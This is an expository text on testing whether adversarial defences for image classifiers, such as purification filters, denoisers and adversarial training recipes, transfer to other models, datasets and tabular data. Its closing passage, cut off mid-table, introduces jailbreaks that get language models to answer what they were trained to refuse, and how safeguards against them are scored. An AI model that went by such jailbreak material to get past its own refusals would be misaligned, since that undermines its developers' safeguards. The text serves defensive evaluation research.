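Several similar datasets may add less evidence than the same number of dissimilar ones. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, architectures ranked much the same by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with very small images, which suggests that the three datasets partly repeat the same test. But similar architecture rankings don't guarantee that a defence will perform similarly across datasets, as Metasift's contrasting results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 show.

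Carlini and colleagues want developers to say if their defence works only on images. For other defences, they suggest at least a brief test on another type of input. Audio is the easiest to try next because a recording, like an image, consists of many nearly continuous values. A defence designed for images is often harder to apply to text, which consists of separate words or characters.

### An invented example, and what to cut

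Suppose a team has built two filters, A and B, and wants to know which one protects image classifiers better in general. The team developed both using a single residual network. For the test, it has chosen eight other classifiers: four residual networks, two vision transformers and two convolutional networks without shortcut connections. It has two datasets with 10,000 test images each, and one trained copy of each classifier for each dataset. The filters are also trained networks, so the team trains each filter three times on each dataset, with three seeds.

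Two filters, eight classifiers, two datasets and three seeds make 2 × 8 × 2 × 3 = 96 defended evaluations. Retraining a filter doesn't change the undefended classifiers, so they need only 8 × 2 = 16 evaluations. The main comparison is the difference in robust accuracy between A and B at 8/255, averaged over the three seeds for each classifier on each dataset.

If this takes too much computing time, the team can first use fewer images. With 1,000 instead of 10,000, each evaluation takes about a tenth of the time, and the 95% margin of error for a result near 50% grows from about one percentage point to three. The team can no longer detect small differences on a single classifier, but the claim about classifiers in general is only slightly weaker if the gain varies by about ten points from one classifier to another.

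The team can also reduce the number of evaluations by testing fewer combinations of seed and classifier. According to *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a network's random starting weights cause much less variation in ordinary benchmark results than the division of the data into training and test sets. This may not be true of filters under attack, so testing only one trained version of each filter would be risky. The team can instead keep all three versions and place just one in front of each classifier, in rotation. This takes 32 defended evaluations and follows the paper's advice to vary as many sources of randomness as possible, but the team cannot then separate the effect of retraining a filter from the effect of changing the classifier.

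In the table, each row keeps the cuts made in the rows above it.

| Design | Defended evaluations | Undefended evaluations | What the team can no longer claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 96 | 16 | – |
| One version of each filter per classifier | 32 | 16 | How much the result changes when a filter is retrained |
| Two residual networks instead of four | 24 | 12 | How much results vary among residual networks, except very roughly |
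| One dataset | 12 | 6 | That the result holds on other data |
| Residual networks only | 4 | 2 | That the result holds for other architectures |
| One residual network | 2 | 1 | Anything beyond that one system |

Which experiments to cut first depends on the claim. A team that wants to protect one type of network on many kinds of data would drop the other architectures first and keep both datasets. Whatever the claim, the team should keep the undefended evaluations, since they take less computation than the defended ones and show whether the attack works at all. It also shouldn't weaken the attack to save time, because that could inflate the robust accuracy in every row of the table.

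## Putting one protective filter in front of many classifiers

Filters are the easiest defences to test for transfer, because they need no new training for each classifier. Some filters keep most of their effect in front of a held-out classifier on simple images such as handwritten digits, but they keep less of it on small colour photographs, and some lose it entirely.

### Why a filter can protect one classifier and fail on another

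Write $F$ for the classifier and $G$ for the filter, so the defended system is $F(G(x))$. When the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the classifier receives

$$G(x+\delta)=x+r$$

The remainder $r$ is whatever the filter failed to remove, plus any changes the filter itself made. The classifier still answers correctly if its answer depends little on the details that $r$ changes.

Suppose a filter removes 90% of any change to an image's fine texture but only 10% of any change to its colours. An attacker can shift either property by 8 units, and a shift of 5 or more fools a classifier that relies on that property. Behind this filter, a classifier that relies on texture receives a shift of 0.8 and still answers correctly, while one that relies on colour receives a shift of 7.2 and answers wrongly.

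A gradient attack on the whole system can find such gaps, because the search moves towards changes that pass through the filter and also affect the classifier behind it.

A filter trained with only one classifier is likely to have gaps of this kind. Cann, Colbert and Amer (2022), in *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors*, explain why, using a distinction that other researchers drew in 2019. Some attacks exploit patterns that do help to predict the class but that a small change can reverse. Classifiers trained on similar data tend to rely on the same patterns, so they share this weakness. Other attacks exploit a quirk of one network, such as a badly placed boundary between two classes. A filter trained with a single network learns to correct for both, because both cause errors. Its corrections for that network's quirks don't help other networks, and it hasn't been trained to correct for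 theirs.

The filter can cause errors by altering images even when there is no attacker. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, trace some of these errors to a difference in training. Developers often train classifiers on images with randomly changed colours or angles, but they usually don't train diffusion models this way because the models would then generate unnatural pictures. A diffusion filter may therefore shift an oddly coloured image towards the colours of its training data and remove details that the classifier could have used.

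On ImageNet, images filtered by DiffPure scored 25.5 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the original, while images from a filter that Chen and Lu trained directly to restore attacked images scored 34.8. This means DiffPure's squared error was roughly eight times as large.

### Autoencoders trained on attacks against the whole system

The developers of HGD, a denoising filter from 2018, trained it on a fixed set of attack images they had made against undefended classifiers. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) recount in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* that HGD gave no protection against PGD attacks computed through the filter and the classifier together.

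Their own filter, Adversarially-Trained Autoencoder Augmentation (AAA), learns from new attacks throughout its training. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The training repeats three steps:

1. Pick one of several ordinary, already trained source classifiers at random, and keep it unchanged.
2. Run PGD through the filter and this classifier to find a harmful change to each training image.
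3. Adjust the filter so that the classifier does better on the altered images.

After a while, the developers pick another source classifier at random and continue with the same filter. In symbols, the filter $G$ solves

$$\min_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(F(G(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images, and the loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. The formula is the same as for adversarial training, except that training changes only the filter.

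One filter can serve several known classifiers about as well as adversarially training each one separately. On CIFAR-10, Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a single filter by rotating among a ResNet, a VGG-19 and a small convolutional network, then attacked each network through the filter with PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 45.3%, 42.9% and 45.2%, respectively, compared with 45.9%, 39.7% and 36.4% for separate adversarial training. The experiment did not test the filter on a classifier left out of its training.

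The filter at first failed badly in front of a held-out classifier. The researchers trained it with two convolutional networks on MNIST and tested it on a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The network's clean accuracy fell from 98% to 29%, and its robust accuracy was only 12%. The filter's output no longer looked like digits to a person. The loss depends only on the classifier's output, so the filter could learn to produce any pattern that its source classifiers labelled correctly.

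Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the picture. With $\tilde{x}$ for the attacked image, the new loss for one image is

$$L\big(F(G(\tilde{x})),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|G(\tilde{x})-x\big\|^2$$

The second term is the squared difference between the filter's output and the original image, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A held-out classifier has also learned from ordinary digits, so it is more likely to correctly classify output that resembles them.

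With the penalty, robust accuracy on the held-out MNIST network rose from 0% without the filter to 85.33% with it, and clean accuracy stayed at 98%. The attack ran PGD through the whole system, with 100 steps and 50 random starting points. It could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A source network reached 91.1% under the same attack.

This large gain is largely due to the dataset. With a filter trained on only the penalty and no classification loss, the held-out network still reached 82.2%. Vaishnavi and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of MNIST, where many defences that fail on harder data still work.

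Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, was a harder test. The researchers used a single source classifier, so there was no rotation, and again held out a fully connected network. Under PGD through the whole system at a budget of 0.2, the held-out network had 4.33% accuracy without the filter and 49.67% with it. Training the filter with the penalty alone gave 28.7%, and with the classification loss alone 22.5%, so here the filter needed both terms. The filter lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 74.4%. Adversarial training of the same network did better on both measures, with 61.3% robust accuracy and 79.1% clean accuracy.

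On CIFAR-10, the filter protected its source classifiers but not the held-out ones. Vaishnavi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the images. They give no figures for the held-out classifiers, so readers can't tell whether the filter protected them slightly or not at all.

### What training with several classifiers changes

An earlier study from the same year, *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, shows more clearly how the choice of source classifiers affects transfer. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) trained a similar filter on MNIST with one convolutional network and placed it in front of four others. They used PGD to attack the filter and classifier together on 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

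Under the PGD attack, the source network reached 94.8% accuracy, and three held-out networks, also convolutional, reached between 88.2% and 90.9%. Across all the attacks in the study, these three scored up to 11 points lower than the source. The fourth held-out network, which was fully connected, reached only 71.8% under PGD. Li and colleagues describe its losses as 20–30%, but the largest was slightly more, at 32.5 points (from 82.7% to 50.2%). This was under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to an input that fools the classifier.

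They then trained the filter with three convolutional networks at once, summing the losses. This left only two of the original four networks held out, one convolutional and one fully connected. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 90.9% to 93.4% on the convolutional network and from 71.8% to 85.4% on the fully connected one, whose clean accuracy also rose from 79.7% to 95.0%.

The improvement was largest on the network that least resembled the sources, probably because the filter can no longer achieve a low loss with distorted images that only one network can classify. It has to produce images that all three sources can classify, and a fourth network is more likely to classify those too. However, the results come from a single training run, and the study doesn't report undefended scores for the held-out networks. Those scores were probably close to zero, since the undefended source scored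 1.6% under PGD.

Li and colleagues used no reconstruction penalty on MNIST, yet their filter transferred far better than AAA did without one. The two studies used different autoencoders and classifiers, and neither isolates the cause of the gap. The penalty evidently helped AAA, but not every filter needs it.

### Transfer on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues left transfer on CIFAR-10 for later work, and in 2022 Cann and colleagues reported some success there. Like Vaishnavi and colleagues, they used a U-Net, a kind of autoencoder with direct links that carry fine detail past the compression. Their loss was different. It compares the classifier's raw scores for the filtered attack image with its scores for the original image:

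$$\ell\big(F(G(\tilde{x})),\,F(x)\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, the filter learns from ten scores per image, which carry more information than the correct label alone. Cann and colleagues also tried a penalty on pixel differences, but it did not affect performance.

They trained the filter with a ResNet-18, then attacked the filter and each classifier together as a single model, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The figures here are accuracy under attack, averaged over five runs. The ResNet-18 used to train the filter reached 49.9%, against 0.0% without the filter. A second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random start, reached 37.7%. MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, reached 27.4%.

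So changing only the seed removed 12 of the 50 points. This is consistent with the filter having partly learned the quirks of one trained network. A filter may therefore protect less after the classifier behind it is routinely retrained.

The filter also lowered clean accuracy more on held-out classifiers than on the source. With the filter, clean accuracy was 75.9% on the source, 58.9% on the second ResNet-18 and 44.5% on MobileNetV2. Few users would accept a filter that causes a classifier to mislabel more than half of ordinary images.

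How well a filter transfers between two architectures can depend on which one it was trained with. A filter trained with ResNet-50 gave the smaller ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 38.5%, but a filter trained with ResNet-18 gave ResNet-50 only 28.0%.

Using several source classifiers helped here too. Cann and colleagues drew up to six from a pool of two ResNet-18s, two MobileNetV2s and two SqueezeNets, and held out a VGG16. During training, they attacked all the sources together, searching for changes that raised the average loss, which favours weaknesses the sources share. Robust accuracy on the VGG16 was clearly higher with two or more sources than with one, and levelled off at about three. Clean accuracy kept rising up to six.

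In a test of transfer between datasets, a filter trained with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 gave a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 a robust accuracy of 52.7% at a budget of 2/255, but only 5.8% at 8/255. These are the best of five runs, so the averages were lower. A test at the smaller budget alone would have suggested that the filter transferred well.

### Held-out classifiers that were already robust

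A filter can look transferable because the classifiers behind it were already robust. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a filter on attacks against the whole system, with an added penalty on pixel differences. Their source classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and they tested the filter on three held-out ResNet-18s made robust by other versions of adversarial training.

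With the filter, the three networks reached 41.7%, 41.7% and 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD through the whole system at 8/255. Without any filter, they reached 43.3%, 43.6% and 48.5%. The best of three older filters reached only 27.4%, 29.0% and 34.3%. Zhou and colleagues used three attacks on each network, and the filter lowered robust accuracy in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. It raised clean accuracy by about one point or less on average.

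The older filters could make a robust classifier much easier to attack. HGD, for example, reduced the first network's accuracy under attack from 43.3% to 7.9%. The attacker could use the filter to turn a small change in the input into a larger one than the classifier had learned to resist.

In another version, Zhou and colleagues trained the filter and its classifier together, then moved only the filter to other classifiers. This version did slightly better than no filter in four of the nine cases and worse in five.

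Since the held-out classifiers were already robust, the experiment couldn't show whether the filter would protect an ordinary classifier. To test this, Cann and colleagues later trained a filter together with a ResNet-18 by the same method, put the filter in front of classifiers without adversarial training, and attacked the whole system at 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0.4% for another ResNet-18 and 0.0% for MobileNetV2. Nearly all the robustness had been in the jointly trained classifier, so it didn't transfer with the filter.

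### Phase and amplitude prompts

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-Aware Prompting* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent defence that adds learned patterns to the image. It starts from the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitude is the strength of each wave and mostly carries texture. The phase is the wave's position and mostly carries outlines.

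For each class, Xu and colleagues train one pattern, or prompt, to add to the image's phase and another to add to its amplitude. The classifier first guesses the image's class, then the defence adds the prompts for that class, and the classifier classifies the modified image. For an ordinary ResNet-18, the weight of the amplitude prompts ended at zero, so only the phase prompts had any effect.

They trained the prompts with this ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and moved them to three held-out networks. They attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks that needs no tuning, at a perturbation size of 8/255. Under attack, every network had 0% accuracy without the prompts. With them, accuracy was 37.3% for ResNet-18, 34.3% for VGG19, 41.8% for WideResNet-28-10, and 10.1% for the Swin Transformer. The prompts seem to have transferred almost completely between convolutional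 networks but only weakly to the transformer.

These figures probably come from attacks on the classifier alone, because Xu and colleagues treat an attacker who knows the prompts as a separate case. In the same paper, simply blurring the images raised the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy against AutoAttack from 0% to 25.9%, so much of the gain from the prompts may also come from disrupting changes that the attacker computed without taking the prompts into account.

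Xu and colleagues ran an attack that used the prompts, but only on ResNet-18, the source network, and after retraining the prompts to resist it. Robust accuracy was 28.0% after 20 attack steps and 17.6% after 40, so it might fall further with more steps. The attack used the prompts of the correct class, whereas the defence uses those of the classifier's first guess, so the attack may have missed image changes that work by making the first guess wrong. The paper does not show how the held-out networks would perform against an attacker who knows the prompts.

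The table puts these results side by side. All accuracies are under attack.

| Study and data | Source | Held-out | Attack and budget | Attack through the filter? | Held-out, no filter | Source, with filter | Held-out, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, MNIST | One convolutional network | Fully connected network | PGD, 0.3 | Yes | Not given | 94.8% | 71.8% |
| Same | Three convolutional networks | Fully connected network | PGD, 0.3 | Yes | Not given | 93.8–95.7% (two of three) | 85.4% |
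| Vaishnavi and colleagues, MNIST | Two convolutional networks | Fully connected network | PGD, 0.3 | Yes | 0% | 91.1% | 85.3% |
| Same, Fashion-MNIST | One network | Fully connected network | PGD, 0.2 | Yes | 4.3% | 64.0% | 49.7% |
| Cann and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Second ResNet-18 | PGD, 8/255 | Yes | Not given | 49.9% | 37.7% |
| Same | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | PGD, 8/255 | Yes | Not given | 49.9% | 27.4% |
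| Zhou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Robust ResNet-18 | Three other robust ResNet-18s | PGD, 8/255 | Yes | 43.3–48.5% | 46.1% | 41.7–46.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Probably not | 0% | 37.3% | 34.3% |
| Same | ResNet-18 | Swin Transformer | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Probably not | 0% | 37.3% | 10.1% |

Cann and colleagues' results are the only CIFAR-10 results in the table that combine an attack through the filter with held-out classifiers that had no adversarial training. They are the best evidence here that a filter's robustness can transfer to other classifiers on colour photographs, but they also show a large loss of robustness in the transfer.

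### Removing random noise instead of the attacker's change

A filter may transfer more easily if its task doesn't depend on the classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presents such a filter for randomised smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, the defender can prove, with a small chance of error, that no alteration to the image below a certain size would change the answer.

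The method works with any classifier in principle, but ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so the winning margin is usually too small. Salman and colleagues therefore pass the noisy image through a denoiser before it reaches the classifier. The denoiser only has to remove the noise that the defender added, which has the same known distribution for every classifier. It doesn't have to recognise the attacker's changes.

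They first trained the denoiser to restore clean images, then adjusted it so that a classifier gave the denoised image the same label as the original. If the protected classifier is a commercial service, its gradients are not available for this second stage, so other classifiers must be used as sources instead.

The results are certified accuracies, the share of images that the system classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. They are lower bounds on accuracy under attack, so a stronger attack within the budget cannot reduce them. The budget is the maximum Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

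On ImageNet at a budget of 0.5, a held-out ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% without a denoiser and 31% with one trained using a smaller ResNet. A denoiser trained using the ResNet-50 gave 33%, so holding the network out lowered accuracy by only two points. Retraining the classifier on noisy images, which the denoiser is meant to avoid, gave 52%.

The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, where the held-out network was a ResNet-110 and the denoiser was trained with 14 other classifiers. At a budget of 0.25, certified accuracy rose from 7% to 45%, compared with 56% for a denoiser trained with the ResNet-110. At 0.5, it rose from 3% to 20%, compared with 41%, so the held-out network got only about half of the protection it would have had from a denoiser trained with it.

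A denoiser needed only one source if it had first been trained to restore clean images, but it needed more if it was trained only to preserve labels. Restoring clean images is a training objective that doesn't depend on any classifier, much like the reconstruction penalty in AAA.

These proofs cover only small changes. A Euclidean budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, allows each pixel value to change by about a third of one level, compared with eight levels for a budget of 8/255. The ImageNet test also used only classifiers from the ResNet family.

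Salman and colleagues also tested their denoisers on four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models were secret. The denoisers raised certified accuracy on all four. Denoisers whose source classifier was a ResNet generally did best, although the researchers plotted the best of three denoisers for each service. They used only 100 images, so each accuracy is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points either way.

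### Diffusion filters with several classifiers

Developers can train a diffusion filter such as DiffPure on images alone, so the training can't fit it to one classifier's quirks. They still have to choose how much noise the filter adds, because too little leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the content of the image. Chen and Lu point out that developers usually tune such settings by measuring accuracy on validation images. The classifier used to measure that accuracy is a source classifier, even though it played no part in the filter's training.

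Recent papers often test these filters with more than one classifier. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) uses two architectures, and *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) puts one diffusion model in front of several ready-made ImageNet classifiers. The second paper measures accuracy under attack on 512 images, so a result near 50% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. Smaller differences between classifiers may be due to the choice of images.

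A weak attack is a greater worry because it can inflate the results for every classifier at once, much as one inflated DiffPure's first published figure. *Divide and Conquer* uses PGD averaged over the filter's randomness, with 200 steps on the smaller images but only 20 on ImageNet, so its ImageNet results may be more optimistic.

*AMRM-Pure*, which had the best robust accuracy on two held-out networks, computes gradients through the entire diffusion process, as a full attack should. But it uses them in AutoAttack, even though it cites evidence that averaged PGD is more effective against diffusion filters, so its lead over the other filters might change under averaged PGD. It tests on 512 images per dataset.

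Some diffusion filters include steps that block the gradient. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists its results by target classifier, but its adaptive attack follows the gradient only through the diffusion part of the filter and leaves out the part that smooths the image. An attack that approximated the missing gradient might do better against every classifier listed.

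Chen and Lu trained their own filter, which isn't a diffusion model, on the small images of CIFAR-10, and report that it did better on ImageNet than diffusion filters trained on ImageNet itself. But they tested it only against attacks designed without taking the filter into account. HGD also did well in such tests before other researchers attacked it together with its classifier.

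## Repeating a training method or safeguard on other models

A training recipe, unlike a filter, is only a set of instructions. To find out whether it works in general, an evaluator has to train other classifiers with it and check whether they improve too.

An adversarial training recipe usually leaves some settings open, such as the budget during training, the number of attack steps, and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The developer has often tuned these settings on one architecture. If the recipe does badly on another architecture with the same settings, the recipe may not suit that architecture, or only the settings may be wrong. An evaluator who retunes the settings for each architecture learns how well the recipe can do, but then has to put the same effort into tuning any rival recipe. Either approach is reasonable if the evaluator reports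 which one they used.

### When the better recipe changes with the classifier

Suppose a team trains a residual network and a vision transformer with each of two recipes, A and B, and attacks all four networks in the same way. These invented figures are robust accuracies:

| Classifier | Recipe A | Recipe B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 50% | 45% | +5 points |
| Vision transformer | 42% | 52% | −10 points |

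The *interaction* between defence and classifier is the amount by which the difference between two defences changes from one classifier to another. Write $R_{A,1}$ for the robust accuracy of recipe A on the first classifier, and so on. Then

$$I=(R_{A,1}-R_{B,1})-(R_{A,2}-R_{B,2})$$

Here $I$ is 5 − (−10) = 15 points. If it were zero, A would lead by the same amount on both classifiers, and testing on either one would be enough to compare the recipes. An interaction doesn't always change which recipe is better. If A led by 5 points on the residual network and by 20 on the transformer, the interaction would be just as large, but A would be better on both.

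In the table, the better recipe depends on the classifier, which an average doesn't show. B has the higher average, 48.5% against 46%. If the team had tested three such residual networks and one transformer, A would have had the higher average, 48% against about 47%. Averaging the recipes' ranks instead of their accuracies has the same weakness, because the result still depends on the mix of classifiers tested.

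The formula also works when B stands for no defence. The interaction is then the difference between A's gains on the two classifiers.

An interaction combines four measurements, so chance affects it more than a single result. Suppose that robust accuracy varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of one point. With one trained network per cell, the standard error of $I$ is two points. An apparent interaction of three points could then easily be due to chance, while one of 15 points could not. Training four networks per cell would halve the standard error but take 16 training runs.

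### Controlled comparisons on ImageNet

To measure an interaction, the evaluator has to change only the recipe. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) did this for 11 training techniques on ImageNet. They trained several architectures with and without each technique and attacked the resulting networks. Their robustness score is 100% minus the attacker's success rate. Unlike robust accuracy, this score can exceed the network's clean accuracy, presumably because it leaves out images the network already got wrong.

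Tang and colleagues found that replacing the common optimiser SGD with AdamW helped some architectures and harmed others. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. On MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, the switch raised the score against PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. On ResNet and RegNetX, which are larger convolutional networks, it lowered robustness in most cases. A team that tried AdamW only on MobileNetV3 might have recommended it for every network.

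AdamW also raised MobileNetV3's clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%. The shared settings may therefore have trained this network poorly with SGD, and some of the robustness gain may come from better training in general. Using the same settings for every network controls the comparison, but those settings can still suit some architectures better than others.

Other techniques helped in different degrees. Averaging a network's weights over the course of training raised one RegNetX network's score from 19.6% to 24.2% at a budget of 0.5/255, but it made comparatively little difference to vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. (An MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches, as a transformer does, but combines them in a simpler way.)

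Adversarial training greatly improved robustness to attack on convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers alike. The loss of clean accuracy, however, varied so much that it reversed the order of two networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 57.8% | −18.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 66.6% | 60.1% | −6.5 points |

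A second version of the recipe trained on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. It raised clean accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0% for ViT-B/16 and from 62.6% to 68.3% for an MLP-Mixer, while convolutional networks still lost clean accuracy. It also raised ViT-B/16's score against the worst of several attacks at 2/255 from 0.06% to 22.3%. The usual warning that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy would therefore have been wrong for ViT-B/16.

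The result changed again when Tang and colleagues used the settings that usually suit transformers best, which include heavy random changes to the training images. With these settings, ordinary adversarial training didn't converge, so the network never learned the task. They suspect that adding adversarial changes to the random ones made the images too hard to learn. The half-and-half version still worked, although they trained it with a much smaller perturbation budget, 0.5/255 instead of 16/255. So a recipe can fail on an architecture it suits because of other training settings. An evaluator should count such failures as results, since leaving them out makes a recipe look more widely useful than it is.

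Which of two architectures is more robust can also depend on the perturbation budget. Under PGD at 0.5/255, DeiT models, which are vision transformers, were more robust than ResNeXt models, a variant of residual networks. At 2/255, the ResNeXt models were more robust. All of these networks had ordinary training, so the training recipe doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal may not matter much in practice, because ordinary networks have almost no robustness left at 2/255 (0.06% for ViT-B/16). Still, a team that compares recipes on several architectures should repeat the comparison at more than one budget, because the way a recipe's effect differs between architectures could also change with the budget.

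Even this study could not use the same optimiser for every model. Tang and colleagues trained the convolutional networks with SGD and the transformers and MLP-Mixers with AdamW, because SGD can make transformer training fail. Their own results show that the optimiser affects robustness, so it may explain some of the difference they found between these families. The comparisons of the same architecture with and without a technique don't have this problem.

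### Adversarial training on tables

The gain from adversarial training can depend on the combination of architecture and dataset. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) found this in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, where they tested three neural networks for tabular data on three datasets. TabTransformer is a transformer for tables, RLN learns how strongly to regularize each weight, and VIME first learns to fill in missing values. The datasets contain web addresses, some used for phishing; loan applications; and network traffic, some from botnets (groups of hijacked computers).

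The researchers trained each network twice on each dataset, once normally and once adversarially. They attacked all 18 networks with full knowledge of each one. The attack starts with two fast gradient searches, then runs a slower evolutionary search on the inputs that withstand them. An altered input counts as a success only if it obeys the rules of the data. For example, a loan applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

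The table gives robust accuracy first with normal training, then with adversarial training. It covers only inputs that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses and applications that the lender should reject.

| Dataset | RLN | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 12.3% → 56.2% | 8.8% → 56.7% | 49.2% → 69.7% |
| Loans | 0.1% → 66.1% | 13.5% → 70.8% | 6.6% → 14.7% |
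| Botnets | 94.0% → 97.1% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 40.8% → 94.0% |

On the loan data, adversarial training raised RLN's robust accuracy by 66 points and VIME's by only 8. On the botnet data, RLN gained 3 points and VIME gained 53. The average of the nine gains is 33 points, but none of the nine is within ten points of that average. These differences were not predictable from performance on unaltered data. On the loan data, the three normally trained networks separated risky from safe applications almost equally well.

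Some of the gains from adversarial training were small because the model had little room to improve. On the botnet data, for example, TabTransformer already withstood every attack on the inputs it classified correctly. This doesn't explain VIME's result on the loan data, where it gained 8 points even though its clean accuracy after adversarial training, 65.4%, allowed a gain of up to 59.

Simonetto and colleagues describe two of the normally trained networks as completely robust on the botnet data. A weak attack could also produce this result, because an attack has to satisfy all 360 of the dataset's rules. The slower search did find successful changes against VIME on the same data, but this doesn't prove that it was strong enough against TabTransformer.

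The researchers tuned each network's settings for normal training and reused them for adversarial training, so VIME might have done better on the loan data with settings tuned for adversarial training. They ran each attack with five seeds, so their error margins cover randomness in the attack but not in the training. Random variation in training is very unlikely to explain differences of 50 points or more, but it could explain RLN's three-point gain on the botnet data.

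### Why leaderboard entries don't isolate a recipe

RobustBench contains results for many recipes and architectures, but they are a poor substitute for new training runs because the entries differ in several ways at once. This makes the effect of a recipe hard to separate from the effects of other differences, a problem statisticians call *confounding*. Suppose one entry used recipe A on a large network with extra training images and reached 65% robust accuracy, while another used recipe B on a small network without them and reached 57%. The eight-point lead could come from the recipe, the size of the network, the extra images, or a combination that works only together.

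Confounding has already misled researchers who compared architectures. Earlier studies disagreed about whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Tang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to training, because most of those studies applied heavy random changes to the images when training the transformers but not when training the convolutional networks.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's four rankings. About a quarter of the models in the two main CIFAR rankings used extra data: 26 of 98 on CIFAR-10 and 9 of 38 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, only one of 30 did.

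Bunzel estimated how much clean accuracy each robust model had lost by comparing it with an ordinary network, ideally one of the same architecture. Baselines were available for 184 models, but only 90 had one with the same architecture. For the other 94, Bunzel used a related architecture. For instance, the baseline for WideResNet-70-16 was the smaller WideResNet-40-8, because no ordinary result had been published for the larger network. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy between the robust models and their baselines.

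| Ranking | Robust models | Exact baselines | Difference, all baselines | Difference, exact baselines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 41 | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean budget of 0.5 | 20 | 9 | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 10 | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 30 | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

The robust models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking score an average of 12.0 points lower than the best ordinary classifier of any architecture. The gap falls to 7.6 points when they are compared with ordinary classifiers of the same architecture, so more than a third of the 12.0-point gap came from comparing different architectures.

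Even an exact match leaves other differences. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and public collections of models, and the models' developers used their own training settings. A robust model trained with extra data may also be compared with a baseline trained without it. To remove these differences, Bunzel suggests training and testing both kinds of model under one procedure.

These baselines also cover only clean accuracy, not how much robustness each recipe added. An ordinary image network usually scores close to 0% under a strong attack at 8/255, so a robust model's accuracy under that attack is roughly its gain over no defence. That gain doesn't show which of two recipes is better, because a different recipe might have gained more on the same architecture.

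Models with MeanSparse, a step that developers apply after training to make a network more robust, lead all four rankings. These models are built on two sizes of WideResNet and a Swin Transformer, which suggests that MeanSparse works on more than one architecture. But they could also rank first because the networks were already strong without it. Measuring what MeanSparse adds requires each network's score before and after the step.

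Two leaderboard entries that share an architecture, a dataset, a budget and the same training data give a fairer comparison of their recipes on that architecture, although the length of training may still differ. Estimating the interaction between recipe and architecture requires a second such pair, with the same two recipes on another architecture. If the leaderboard doesn't have one, somebody has to train the missing networks.

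### Safeguards for language models

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, it has no limit on pixel changes and no correct class to check the answer against. Researchers instead use a judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases or another language model, to determine whether the attack worked. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, which a good safeguard lowers.

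Many safeguards for language models run outside the model and don't require retraining it, so a developer can move them to another model as easily as an image filter. Image filters often lost some of their effect when developers moved them to another model, and safeguards for language models may too.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), Niloy and Rahaman attacked seven language models but tested their four safeguards on only two of them, with 20 prompts each. These are the attack success rates:

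| Safeguard | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
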